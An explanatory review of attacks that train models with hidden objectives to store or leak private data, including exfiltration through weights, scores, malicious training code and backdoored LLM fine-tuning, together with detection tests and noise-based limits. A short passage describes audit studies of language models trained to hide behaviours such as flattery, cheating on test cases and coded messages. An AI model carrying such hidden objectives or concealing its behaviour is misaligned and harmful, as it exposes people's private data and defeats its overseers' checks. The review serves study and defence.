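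Experiments with random labels suggest that training can fill a network's spare room. If someone assigns each of 50,000 pictures to one of ten classes by rolling a ten-sided die, no pattern connects the pictures with their labels, so a network that gets every label right must have stored them. Each label contains 3.3 bits of information, so the network has stored about 21 kilobytes in total. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which deep networks fitted arbitrary labels. In their own experiments, networks learned tens of thousands of arbitrary associations alongside the claimed task, and they argue that the two goals don't conflict if the network is large enough.

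A model's accuracy on its claimed task gives little indication of how much capacity it has left to store other data. Among gender classifiers of several sizes, the small ones recognised gender about as well as the large ones but stored arbitrary data much less accurately.

### The first measurements

Song and colleagues first considered an attacker who can download the finished model. Their newsgroup classifier, a simple linear model, carried 57 million bits of compressed text, about 70% of its 10,000 training documents. The attacker could recover this text without error. The classifier put 80.60% of new posts under the right topic, compared with 80.58% for a normal one.

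In another test, researchers added a hidden term to the loss that made the network store pictures while it learned its task. The object-recognition network held rough greyscale copies of 455 training pictures. With a low weight on the hidden term, its accuracy did not change, but the pixels in the copies were off by an average of 52 out of 255 brightness levels. A higher weight cut the error to 30 levels but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A network of the same size had more room for pictures when its task was only to tell men from women. It stored 200 faces with an error of 15 levels and lost 0.16 points of accuracy.

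Someone who can only send queries to the model recovers far less. The 2017 study tested the hardest version of this, in which the model returns a bare label:

| Claimed task | Classes | Training examples recovered | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | 2 | 17 faces | 97.44% | 96.94% |
| Object in a picture | 10 | 50 pictures | 92.89% | 91.48% |
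| Topic of a newsgroup post | 20 | 79 documents | 80.51% | 79.94% |
| Identity from a face | 530 | 44 faces | 90.08% | 86.36% |

The attack recovered the first 100 words of each post and approximate versions of the pictures. Song and colleagues attributed the large loss in the last row to the number of classes. The best results for text assumed that the attacker knew the vocabulary of the training documents. When the attacker used a general word list, recovery from a collection of film reviews became poor as more text was stored.

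Seventeen faces are 0.03% of the 57,000 photographs in that training set, but even one recovered image would be a serious breach of privacy if the training set consisted of medical images. The faces are slow to collect. A 50-by-50-pixel face in 16 shades of grey takes 10,000 bits, and a gender label gives at most one bit, so each face requires at least 10,000 answers from the model.

### Larger thefts, 2023 and 2024

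Al Mamun and colleagues extracted much more data from a model that returns only labels. Their 23.5-million-weight network stored 900,000 random digits, about 300 kilobytes, and still classified 88.16% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. With a simpler training method, storing the same amount of data reduced accuracy to 10.16%, which is no better than guessing, so the training method matters as well as the size of the network. In a smaller test, they recovered nine photographs of faces with 99.9% of the data correct, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

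This network's weights take up 94 megabytes, so 300 kilobytes is about 0.3% of the space. An attacker who acts only through training data and queries can't read or write individual weights. The network also uses some of its capacity to learn which stored item belongs to which query.

The Transpose study returned to attackers who obtain the whole model. Amit and colleagues recovered all 60,000 training images from a small network trained on handwritten digits, and at least 21,200 photographs of 800 celebrities from a classifier of facial attributes. They also recovered at least 5,000 images with recognisable content from CIFAR-10, whose pictures have more varied backgrounds.

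Storing more images mainly reduced image quality. Accuracy on the visible task did not fall and even seemed to rise, which the researchers attribute to the longer training that more images required.

A thief may want a usable training set more than any particular picture. A new digit classifier trained on 30,000 stolen images was right 98.19% of the time, compared with 98.44% for one trained on the originals. A new classifier trained on 4,096 stolen CIFAR-10 pictures was right 61.19% of the time, compared with 78.53% for one trained on the originals.

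Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, adapting it to store 100 images in a chest X-ray classifier. The classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.759 to 0.486, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers were comparing the method with their own, on a different kind of network from those in the original study, so this may not be the best the method can do. Still, good results on digits and celebrity faces don't guarantee that a model will stay accurate on its claimed task in other settings.

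Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, recovered training images through queries alone, although their attacker receives raw scores and not just a label. They recovered 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, from a network trained on CIFAR-100, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.915 to the originals. The network's accuracy on its claimed task fell from 71.4% to 62.2%, a drop that a customer who knew how well such a network normally performs would notice.

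Storing 2,000 pictures lowered accuracy by about as much, to 61.9%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from giving a classifier a second task as different as drawing pictures, rather than from the number of pictures. A network that recognised 400 people lost 8.8 points of accuracy in a similar test.

The same study also tested a network for segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to a structure such as a tumour. This network stored its entire data set of about 3,000 brain MRI images with a smaller drop in performance, of 4.2%. Luzon and colleagues suggest that such networks are especially vulnerable because they normally output images.

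### Scans leaving medical research platforms

Hospitals increasingly store their scans on shared platforms called data lakes. Outside researchers log in remotely and train models there. They can't take scans away, but they can ask to export a model once it performs well enough.

*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) studied what data a dishonest user could take out inside an exported model. The models segmented abdominal CT scans or brain MRI scans, and each could carry 100 complete scans in compressed form. That is half of the 200 CT scans in the public collection they used, or about 7% of the 1,470 brain scans. The recovered scans had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels for CT and 38 for MRI, so a typical pixel was off by about 1% of the brightness range. The copies were good enough to train another segmentation model that worked well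 on real scans.

In this attack, the network only has to carry the scans, not learn them, so its performance on the claimed task need not suffer. Thellier and colleagues later tested the attack in a 30-megabyte model and found no loss in the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted area and the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. The score stayed at 77.0 for brain tumours and 81.5 for the liver scans. But a model of that size had room for only 67 MRI images or 15 CT images, each a single slice of a scan. The 100 complete scans in the earlier study had required exported files of up to 140 megabytes for MRI and 500 megabytes for CT.

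The 2026 method fits far more into the same 30 megabytes, but the copies are less exact. These are the results with 1,641 stored images, about a tenth of what the model could hold:

| Claimed task | Score, normal | Score, with stored images | SSIM of recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours in MRI (Dice) | 77.0 | 73.9 | 0.83 |
| Liver in CT (Dice) | 81.5 | 81.0 | 0.53 |
| Findings in chest X-rays (area under the ROC curve) | 75.9 | 73.6 | 0.64 |

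A brain scan in this collection has 153 slices, so 1,641 images make up about 11 scans. At full capacity, the model held 99 scans, or 8% of the 1,251 in the training collection. Thellier and colleagues report that the segmentation score remained stable as the number of stored scans grew.

Ninety-nine scans contain more than 100 pixels for every weight in the model. A decoder trained on other scans therefore has to fill in most of the detail, as one did for photographs rebuilt from a classifier's scores. The recovered images show recognisable anatomy, but the researchers didn't test whether a doctor could use them or whether anyone could identify the patient. Making the copies more exact reduced the model's accuracy. One variant raised the SSIM for MRI from 0.83 to 0.85 but lowered the Dice score from 73.9 to 68.7.

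Both medical studies assume an attacker who can already access the data and only needs a way to take them out. The attacker may be an authorised researcher or someone using a stolen account. Such an attacker is in a much stronger position than a software author who never sees the data, but a hospital can make this access harder to get by controlling who logs in. The images in the 2026 study remained partly recoverable after the usual steps for cleaning a model before export.

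### Borrowed training tools

An outsider can reach the data through software that the data holder installs. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) studies open-source training tools that someone has altered. To get the data, the attacker needs only the weights that the data holder later releases.

They recovered 100 training images of 64 by 64 pixels almost exactly (SSIM 1.000) from each model. This held for digits, everyday objects and faces, and for five kinds of network. The loss of accuracy was negligible at the setting they used, and 0.87 points when they pushed the method to its limit. Networks with narrow final layers lost more than seven points, which is consistent with the role of spare capacity. One hundred images are a small part of each data set (0.17% of the 60,000 training digits, for example). The study is therefore evidence of near-exact recovery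 on a small scale, whereas the 2026 medical study obtained many more images of lower quality.

Kim and colleagues tested whether users would notice the attack by giving altered code to 30 final-year software students and asking them to train a face-recognition model with it. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with help from a language model. The students had little experience of deep learning, so the result is better evidence about beginners than about professional teams. The attack also depends on the user running the tools unchanged and not using a training method designed to protect privacy.

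### Fine-tuning data in language models

A language model can return stored text directly, so an attacker doesn't have to assemble it from labels or scores. Luzon and colleagues used altered training software to fine-tune a model with 783 million weights on 120,000 programming exercises, then tried to recover 10,000 of the exercises. In 96% of cases, the recovered program did the same job as the original, as judged by a second language model. The score on the claimed task, writing programs, fell from 0.31 to 0.28.

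Recovery was much poorer for ordinary instructions and answers than for code, so the success rate for code doesn't apply to text in general. Of 5,000 stored instruction-and-answer examples, only 27% were recovered with nearly perfect meaning, and 37% were recovered in at least good form.

The supplier of the base model can do more damage because many firms build on the same model. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights. After another party had fine-tuned an altered model on 5,000 private examples, the supplier sent it ordinary queries and recovered up to 76.3% of the private questions and instructions word for word. If the supplier already knew the first word of each, the figure rose to 94.9%.

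These are the users' side of the examples, not the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the questions are more valuable, since a thief who has them can get answers from another model. Altering the base model did no visible harm. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with or without the hidden objective, and the altered version did slightly better on a test of following instructions. Both tests took place before the private fine-tuning, so they measure general ability, not how well the model later did the firm's own task.

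The attack needs less access than Feng and Tramèr's, in which the attacker had to feed numbers straight into the network's first layer. But it works only if the firm's fine-tuning trains the model to predict the users' questions as well as the answers, which several popular tools do by default.

Private data can also include short secrets, such as passwords for online services, identity numbers and telephone numbers. These secrets are rare and follow no pattern, so a model is unlikely to learn them from ordinary text prediction. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that whoever supplies the program code that comes with a model can still recover them. In tests on e-mail summaries, medical questions and programming, the attack recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly by querying the finished model,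 with limited loss on the claimed task. In one of the data sets, secrets made up only about 0.37% of the text.

The victim has to run the supplier's code during fine-tuning, which is a stronger condition than using only the supplier's weights. But this condition is often met, since nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face that the same researchers surveyed ask users to run such code. Real training data can also contain secrets. A 2024 inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator, cited in the paper, found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

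### How much leaks by accident

Models also memorise training data by accident, so some of what an attacker recovers from an altered model may have been recoverable without the alteration. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-weight model and an altered one on the same 5,000 examples, then made the same requests of both. They recovered 9.1% of the private questions from the ordinary model and 39.6% from the altered one. When they reworded the requests, they recovered 4.6% from the ordinary model.

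A firm that chooses an honest supplier therefore reduces this leak but doesn't eliminate it. Like an unaltered model, the altered model memorises the private text by accident, but the dishonest supplier adds a reliable way to make it repeat that text.

Researchers have also extracted complete training examples from ordinary image networks, but Amit and colleagues note that this worked mainly on very small networks trained on a few hundred examples, and that it is harder with large ones. According to Kim and colleagues, other attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to produce a typical member of a class rather than a particular person.

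Accidental leaks are also harder to verify. A language model may produce a convincing telephone number that was not in its training data, so an outsider who extracts a thousand numbers doesn't know which are real. Deliberate storage can remove much of this doubt. In the image experiments of Luzon and colleagues, the network produced only noise when asked for pictures it had not stored. They add that a data owner could use this property to prove that someone had trained a model on the owner's data without permission.

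Larger language models leak more, whether they are ordinary or altered. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, moving from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to one with 32 billion raised the average overlap between an output and the closest private question from 13.4% to 18.7% for ordinary models and from 29.8% to 49.2% for altered ones.

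## Why do ordinary tests miss a hidden objective, and what can detect it?

A customer who receives a classifier usually runs it on a test set and counts the correct answers. This check uses only the highest-scoring class for each image and ignores the exact scores, which can carry a second message without changing that class.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has data stored in its weights. The customer runs the model on ordinary inputs, but someone can recover the stored records only by reading the weights or making the right requests.

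An accuracy test can therefore reveal a hidden objective only if the objective harms the claimed task. The harm was obvious on TinyImageNet, where the vicious classifiers with the medium weight on the hidden objective lost more than four points of accuracy. But the smile detectors that leaked gender through their raw scores lost no measurable accuracy, and many other losses fall between these two.

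### How much honest models differ

Two networks of the same design rarely have exactly the same accuracy, even without a hidden objective, because training involves chance. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network 500 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. Accuracy averaged 90.70% and ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Results near 90.5% were about as common as results near 91%.

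On the same dataset, the vicious classifier that Malekzadeh and Gündüz trained with a low weight was half a percentage point less accurate than their honest one. A customer who had trained only one honest network for comparison could easily have attributed that gap to chance. With the medium weight, the gap was a full point, which is larger than the shortfall in Picard's worst run. The two studies used different networks, so this comparison is rough.

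*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated this kind of experiment on a much larger scale, with 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths. For the two longest training lengths, the standard deviation was 0.15 to 0.19 points, and the best network beat the worst by 1.4 to 1.7 points.

To check whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. Most of the variation in test accuracy arose because the test set was small enough for some networks to do well on it by chance. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was 20 times smaller than the variance in test accuracy, which implies a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 0.03 points.

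Using more than one test set helps a customer distinguish a real loss of accuracy from bad luck, which tends to disappear on the next set. With enough test pictures and several networks of the same design trained without a hidden objective, a customer could detect a loss of half a percentage point, or even less.

Few customers have those honest networks, however. Picard's networks averaged 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and Jordan's averaged 94.4%, and the difference of almost four points comes entirely from honest choices about design and training. A customer whose purchased model scores 91% doesn't know whether it should have scored 92%.

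### What the weights and the training code reveal

A customer who has the weights can't read the training loss from them. A large difference from a known honest model's weights is not evidence of a hidden objective, because honest models for the same task can have very different weights, as Malekzadeh and Gündüz point out. For example, reordering the filters in a layer changes the list of weights but need not change any of the model's answers.

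The training code is more informative, but someone who receives only a finished smile detector doesn't have it. Amit and colleagues think that reading the code before running it is generally the most effective way to prevent their attack. But reading code takes time and skill, and many legitimate programs also make several training passes over the same weights, so that pattern doesn't prove an attack. In a user study by Kim and colleagues, nearly all the participants missed the malicious part of the code they were given.

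Researchers have therefore proposed tests of the finished model. Each looks for a different side effect of a hidden objective.

### Unusually uncertain answers

If a classifier encodes extra information in its scores, its individual answers may become less confident, which raises their entropy. The theory didn't establish whether this happens in practice. Malekzadeh and colleagues measured the entropy of classifiers that sorted faces into three age bands. Some of these classifiers also leaked race, divided into three groups. The maximum entropy for three classes is 1.58 bits.

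| Classifier | Honesty | Curiosity | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.43% | 58.14% | 0.48 bits |
| Raw scores, low weight | 81.32% | 82.97% | 0.63 bits |
| Raw scores, medium weight | 80.23% | 84.82% | 0.76 bits |
| Soft scores, low weight | 81.04% | 73.34% | 0.72 bits |
| Soft scores, medium weight | 69.12% | 80.81% | 1.05 bits |

All four curious classifiers made less confident predictions than the standard one, and entropy rose with the weight on the hidden objective. The test is also easy to run because it needs only the model's predictions on a batch of ordinary, unlabeled photographs.

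The entropy signal is strongest when a classifier's low accuracy would already raise suspicion. The classifier with 1.05 bits of entropy was right only 69% of the time. The classifier in the second row was as accurate as the standard one and leaked race 83% of the time, yet its entropy was only 0.15 bits higher. Entropy also doesn't measure how much a classifier leaks, since the soft-score classifier with the low weight had higher entropy than the one in the second row but leaked less.

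The customer also has to know what entropy is normal for the task. An honest classifier is less confident when the photographs are blurred or the classes overlap. Some developers also discourage high confidence on purpose. Picard's honest networks, for example, used label smoothing, a common technique that penalises near-certain predictions.

Normal output entropy does not rule out a hidden objective either, because Malekzadeh and colleagues also trained curious classifiers whose outputs had no more entropy than a standard classifier's.

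### Trying to decode a private attribute

An auditor can test for the leak more directly. The auditor collects photographs labelled with a sensitive attribute, runs the suspect classifier on them and trains a decoder to predict the attribute from the scores, then repeats this with an honest classifier for the same task. If the decoder does much better on the suspect classifier's scores, those scores carry information that the claimed task doesn't explain.

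Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators could run such checks on commercial services. They build on a proposal by Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth that regulators should carry out controlled, confidential and automated experiments instead of waiting for complaints. The regulator would only need to send inputs and receive outputs, so the provider could keep the weights secret.

The published curiosity figures indicate what an auditor could find with a decoder as good as the provider's. For gender, the honest-but-curious smile detector with raw scores was 29 points above the standard one. A few hundred test photographs would be enough to show a gap that wide, because with 400 the margin of error on each figure is below five percentage points. The auditor would need more photographs to train the decoder, but not an unusual number.

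The hard part is choosing which attribute to test for. The provider chose it before training and doesn't have to tell anyone. An auditor who tests for gender, race and age will pass a classifier that leaks signs of an illness. The attribute may also be something that nobody has recognised as visible in the data, as with race in chest X-rays.

Testing for every attribute doesn't fully solve the problem. The auditor needs labels for each one, and Malekzadeh and colleagues note that good labelled data are usually held by the service providers, the parties under suspicion. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest classifier tested for all 40 CelebA attributes will trigger two on average. The auditor can repeat the suspicious comparisons on new photographs, but this takes more labelled data. Even a test for the right attribute can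 miss the leak, because the auditor's decoder may be worse than the provider's or lack a secret key.

The test should be better at finding a classifier that leaks the whole input. If a provider can rebuild a recognisable face from the scores, those scores probably also reveal the person's gender, hair colour and glasses, and the auditor could detect the leak through any of these attributes. Nobody seems to have measured how well the test finds such classifiers.

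### Training the model a little further

Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose a test that doesn't require the auditor to guess what the model leaks. They describe the problem as supervised learning in reverse, because the auditor starts with a trained model and tries to work out which loss the developer used to produce it.

A model trained only for its claimed task should already be close to the best solution for that task, so a little more training on it should hardly change the model's answers. A model that was also trained for another objective has probably reached a different solution, so training it on the claimed task alone should change its answers noticeably.

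The auditor needs a small set of new examples labelled for the claimed task, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Run the suspect model on a test set and record its scores.
2. Train the model for a few rounds on the new examples, using the ordinary loss for the claimed task.
3. Run the retrained model on the same test set and compare the two sets of scores.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For the scores ŷ before and ŷ⁺ after the extra training,

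C = average over test images of (ŷ · ŷ⁺) / (‖ŷ‖ ‖ŷ⁺‖)

v = (1 − C) / 2

If nothing changes, C is 1 and v is 0. Suppose the raw scores for an image change from (4, 1) to (4, 2). The predicted class stays the same, but the cosine similarity is 18 / (4.12 × 4.47), or about 0.976, so v is about 0.012. Malekzadeh and Gündüz recommend treating a model as honest only if v is at most 0.01, so an average change of this size would make a model suspect.

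They call v the likelihood that a model is vicious, but it isn't a probability. A v of 0.01 means that the scores turned by about 11 degrees, not that there is a 1% chance the model has a hidden objective.

They tried the test on five image datasets. The honest models' similarity scores mostly stayed very close to 1. The vicious models' scores moved further from 1, and more so when the hidden objective had a higher weight. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the vicious models' scores changed considerably after only a few rounds.

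Those are also the two collections on which the hidden objective reduced accuracy the most. This fits the reasoning behind the test, since a model far from the best solution for its claimed task should be less accurate and should change when retrained. But this pattern also suggests that the test may work best on models that a well-informed customer would already suspect from their low accuracy.

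The reasoning can also fail completely. In the toy model with two adjustable numbers, both losses reached zero at the same time, so further training on the claimed task would not change the model or remove its hidden objective. A large network with spare capacity might come close to the same result.

False alarms are a problem too. The honest CIFAR-10 model had a similarity of about 0.98, or a v of 0.01, which is exactly on the cut-off. Malekzadeh and Gündüz chose the cut-off after seeing these results, so the results don't show how often it would misjudge new models. An honest model's v could shift because its developer stopped training early, used somewhat different data or added an ordinary penalty to the loss. The customer doesn't know the exact loss even when the provider is honest.

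Malekzadeh and Gündüz say that the test can work even when the user can't see the weights, as with encrypted computation. But someone must still be able to train the model further, so the provider would probably have to cooperate. They present the test as an initial effort and a baseline for more practical tests.

### Oddly distributed weights

When the hidden objective is to store training data, it may leave traces in the weights. The 2017 study of malicious training code compared the weights in one layer of an ordinary image classifier with those in the same layer of three altered classifiers. The ordinary classifier's weights formed a bell curve centred on zero.

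The three altered networks each stored data by a different method. In one, the weights had a very different distribution. In another, they clustered more tightly around zero, but a common, legitimate training penalty has a similar effect. The third network looked normal.

The data holder can make this check in seconds, without test data and without running the model. But interpreting the result requires knowing what the distribution normally looks like for that model's design, which the study concluded could make the check hard to use in practice. The comparison covers one kind of network and one layer, and includes no detection or false-alarm rates. An unusual distribution is a good reason to investigate a model further, but a normal one is only weak evidence that the model contains no stored data.

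### Searching for stored images

Amit and colleagues created infected models that produce stored images when run in reverse, from output to input, and designed a test to detect them. A clean network run in reverse should produce only noise, whatever the input, while a network that has learned to store images should produce a picture for some input.

The tester therefore searches for an input that makes the reversed network produce something close to the average image of the training set. The search starts from random numbers and improves them step by step, 300 times in the published experiment. The score is the squared error of the final attempt, and a low score is the warning sign. (The paper says to flag scores above a threshold, but this must be a slip, since the infected models scored lower.)

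Amit and colleagues ran 20 trials on a clean and an infected version of each of five networks. These are the average scores:

| Network | Clean | Infected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| Celebrity faces, transformer | 3.596 | 0.002 |

The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 for four of the networks, so every infected trial scored lower than every clean one. It was 0.95 for the fully connected digit network. This test has the best published results of all those proposed.

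The table also shows why one threshold can't work for all networks. The clean convolutional network for CIFAR-10 scored 0.015, not far above the 0.012 of the infected one for digits. In their 2024 conference slides, Amit and colleagues describe comparing a suspect's score with those of clean models. In three of the five cases, the clean scores hardly varied across the 20 trials, which suggests that the trials repeated the search on the same trained network. If so, they don't show how much scores vary between clean networks.

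Amit and colleagues list three drawbacks of the test: it assumes that the model has stored many images, the defender needs software that can reverse any kind of network, and the search takes extra computing power. Its biggest limitation is that it looks for images stored in one particular way, so a model that passes may still hold data stored by another method. The test also isn't meant to find a smile detector that leaks gender through its scores.

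### Searching for an objective without knowing what it is

Researchers who study language models have tried a more open-ended approach, giving investigators a model with a planted objective and asking them to work out what it is. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high marks from the system that graded it during training, even in ways its developers would not want, and to hide this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

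Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such games need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. They therefore replaced the teams with a language model and built 56 target models for it to investigate. Each target had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and was trained not to admit it.

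The investigator questioned a target at length and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many different pieces of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format.

Tools that used access to the weights to read or alter the target's internal calculations improved the results on some targets, but none matched the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

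The investigator often missed the right answer even with good evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the known test cases. A tool for reading its internal features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The auditor of a classifier has a similar problem, since confirming a suspected leak is much easier than working out which attribute is being leaked.

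The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger investigators may narrow the gap between having a useful tool and using it well.

None of the 14 behaviours was a leak of private data. The closest was inserting coded messages about AI welfare into text that the model treated as future training data. Most of the others, such as flattery, are visible to anyone who reads enough of the model's answers. A smile score of 0.8 looks ordinary even if it leaks private data, so an investigator who relied on conversation or on reading outputs would have little evidence of the leak.

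The investigator also knew that every target had a hidden objective, so the success rates don't measure how often the same method would wrongly flag a model without one. The experiments do show that people and automated systems can sometimes identify an undisclosed objective without being told what kind to look for, which none of the tests for classifiers is designed to do.

### Recent detection work and real cases

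Language models that leak private data through their wording remain hard to detect. In *Synthesis Smuggling*, Galada, Shastri and Ray Choudhury (2026) trained two models to infer a user's gender or age group and hide the result in text the user might share. They regard detecting such hidden behavior from a model's weights as an open question.

Researchers have made more progress on a related problem, in which an attacker takes over the server running a model with no hidden objective and smuggles out the weights through small changes in its answers. The owner can send the same prompts to a trusted server and compare the answers. Uncompromised servers also differ slightly because of rounding in their calculations, so a single mismatch doesn't prove an attack. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore adds up the evidence over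 many answers. Its method limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues, provided the trusted server's normal variation is a fair guide to the other server's.

This method checks whether a server runs the model faithfully, so it can't reveal a hidden objective that the provider trained into the model. The trusted server would run the same weights and give the same leaking answers, so the comparison would show no difference.

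Malekzadeh et al., Amit et al. and Kim et al. all built the leaking models they studied, and none reports a case in a deployed product. This lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no deployed product leaks data this way, because a leaking model can pass the checks that customers normally make.

The evidence that attackers target training software is firmer. Amit and colleagues cite a notice from PyTorch, a widely used training library, about a compromised component in its nightly test versions. That incident involved a malicious package, not a model trained to leak data, but altered training code could reach a data holder the same way.

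## How can the leak be limited when the model is not trusted?

No test reliably finds a hidden objective, so a user who doesn't trust a model needs protection that works whether or not the model leaks. The most direct is to send the provider less information. On a phone, a small program that the provider doesn't control could take the classifier's raw scores and send only part of the information in them to the provider.

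Malekzadeh and colleagues consider it a bit safer to send soft scores instead of raw ones, and they see no loss of usefulness for an honest service. But the protection depends on how the provider trained the model. At the low weight, the provider could infer gender with 97% accuracy from the smile detector's raw scores and 79% accuracy from its soft ones. Their second training method raised the soft-score accuracy to 90% at the same weight.

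Rounding the model's scores also loses little useful information, since 0.9 still indicates fairly high confidence, as 0.93 does. However, a score with one decimal place can carry about 3.5 bits, and gender takes only 1. Rounding should therefore do more to prevent the provider from rebuilding a photograph, which takes many bits, than from learning one attribute.

Returning only the predicted label, without scores, limits the leak the most. If the label is always correct, it reveals only what the correct answer implies. However, the service can no longer use the scores for other purposes, such as seeing when the model is unsure. A shop that checks ages can do without scores because it only needs a yes or a no.

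Users can also add random noise to the scores. Noise much smaller than the differences that carry the second message won't hide it, and larger noise also hides how confident the model is. Malekzadeh and colleagues object that noise makes the answers worse, so users can't simply add it to every model's scores. Malekzadeh and Gündüz add that users would also degrade the service they get from honest providers. If an app scores the same photograph many times, adding fresh noise each time, the provider can average the noise away.

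### A limit that holds for any model

Noise can guarantee a limit on the leak if a trusted program adds it and the model can't bypass that program. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for advertising. Companies that sell to other companies want to know, for example, whether the person reading a web page is a manager at a large software firm. In this design, a model in the reader's browser predicts the size and industry of the reader's employer, and the reader's job function and seniority.

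The design does not rely on the model being trustworthy, because the advertising company may update it every week and outsiders can't easily inspect it. The model runs without a network connection and can only pass its four labels to a small program that rarely changes and that outsiders can check. That program replaces some of the labels at random and releases at most one set per website per week.

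Suppose a label has C possible values. The program keeps the model's choice with probability p and otherwise switches to one of the other values, each with probability q = (1 − p) / (C − 1). The most information that the label can carry, called the channel capacity, is

capacity = log₂(C) − H(p, q, …, q)

The first term is what the label could carry without noise. The second is the entropy of the noise, which is the uncertainty that the random switching adds. Seniority has five values, so the first term is 2.32 bits. The program keeps the model's choice 83.4% of the time and switches to each of the other four values 4.15% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. The capacity is therefore 2.32 − 0.98 = 1.34 bits. The same calculation for all four labels gives:

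| Label | Possible values | Chance of keeping the model's choice | Bits without noise | Bits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 4 | 87% | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Seniority | 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| Job function | 10 | 69% | 3.32 | 1.45 |
| Industry | 20 | 51% | 4.32 | 1.26 |
| Total | | | about 12 | about 5.3 |

The capacities can be summed because the program randomises each label separately. The proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so the limit of 5.3 bits per site per week holds even if the model uses every label to send a message instead of performing its claimed task.

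For comparison, a desktop browser's fingerprint, meaning the technical details the browser reveals, carries about 18 bits, enough to tell some 260,000 browsers apart. At 5.3 bits a week, a malicious model would need more than three weeks to send a fingerprint through the labels on one site. The program also stores its random choices. If the model sends the same label again under the same site identifier, the program outputs the same replacement, so an observer can't average the noise away.

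A limit of 5.3 bits rules out sending a recognisable photograph in any reasonable time, but it doesn't protect a single yes-or-no attribute, which needs only 1 bit. Adding more noise would lower the total only to about 2.4 bits, which is still enough to leak such an attribute. The program would then keep the model's choice of industry only 28% of the time. The limit also covers only the labels, and every website a reader visits still receives the reader's network address and browser type. It also holds only if the small program itself can be trusted.

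Even at the milder setting, almost half the industry labels are wrong. An advertiser can still use them because it knows the noise rates and can correct the totals. If 10% of a site's readers carry a particular seniority label, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.0415) / (0.834 − 0.0415), or about 7.4%. This correction doesn't help a shop that checks ages, because the shop needs the right answer for each customer.

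Noise can make people easier to single out. Tiwari and colleagues simulated 150,000 employees whose employers an observer already knew. With no labels released, 3.7% were unique, all of them in one-person firms. When a simpler version of the design released randomised labels for seniority and job function, 4.5% were unique, because the noise sometimes gave a person a label that nobody else in the firm had. The final design uses only labels that at least 30 people in a firm of that kind would be expected to have, which brought the share back to 3.7%.

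### A score that has to stay close to a reference

Some services need a judgement that doesn't fit into a few fixed labels. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) studies credentials issued by a language model. These are signed statements about a person, based on their private records. The model might read a shopper's purchase history and rate their knowledge of electronics from 0 to 100. A review site could then give more weight to reviews by people with high scores, without seeing what they bought.

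The model runs in secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that shields programs and data even from the machine's operating system. This keeps the purchase history from leaking directly. But the review site may want to fine-tune the model, and it could then train it to hide a private fact in the score.

As a safeguard, Breckenridge and colleagues count a score as valid only if it is within 5 points of the original model's score for the same records. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to leak one of two facts, the shopper's gender or whether the shopper had bought a certain collectible doll. The doll stood for any purchase that someone might want to keep private. Half the shoppers were in each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

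| Private fact | Recovered without the tolerance | Recovered within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97–100% | 55–65% |
| Purchase of the doll | 85–95% | 45–55% |

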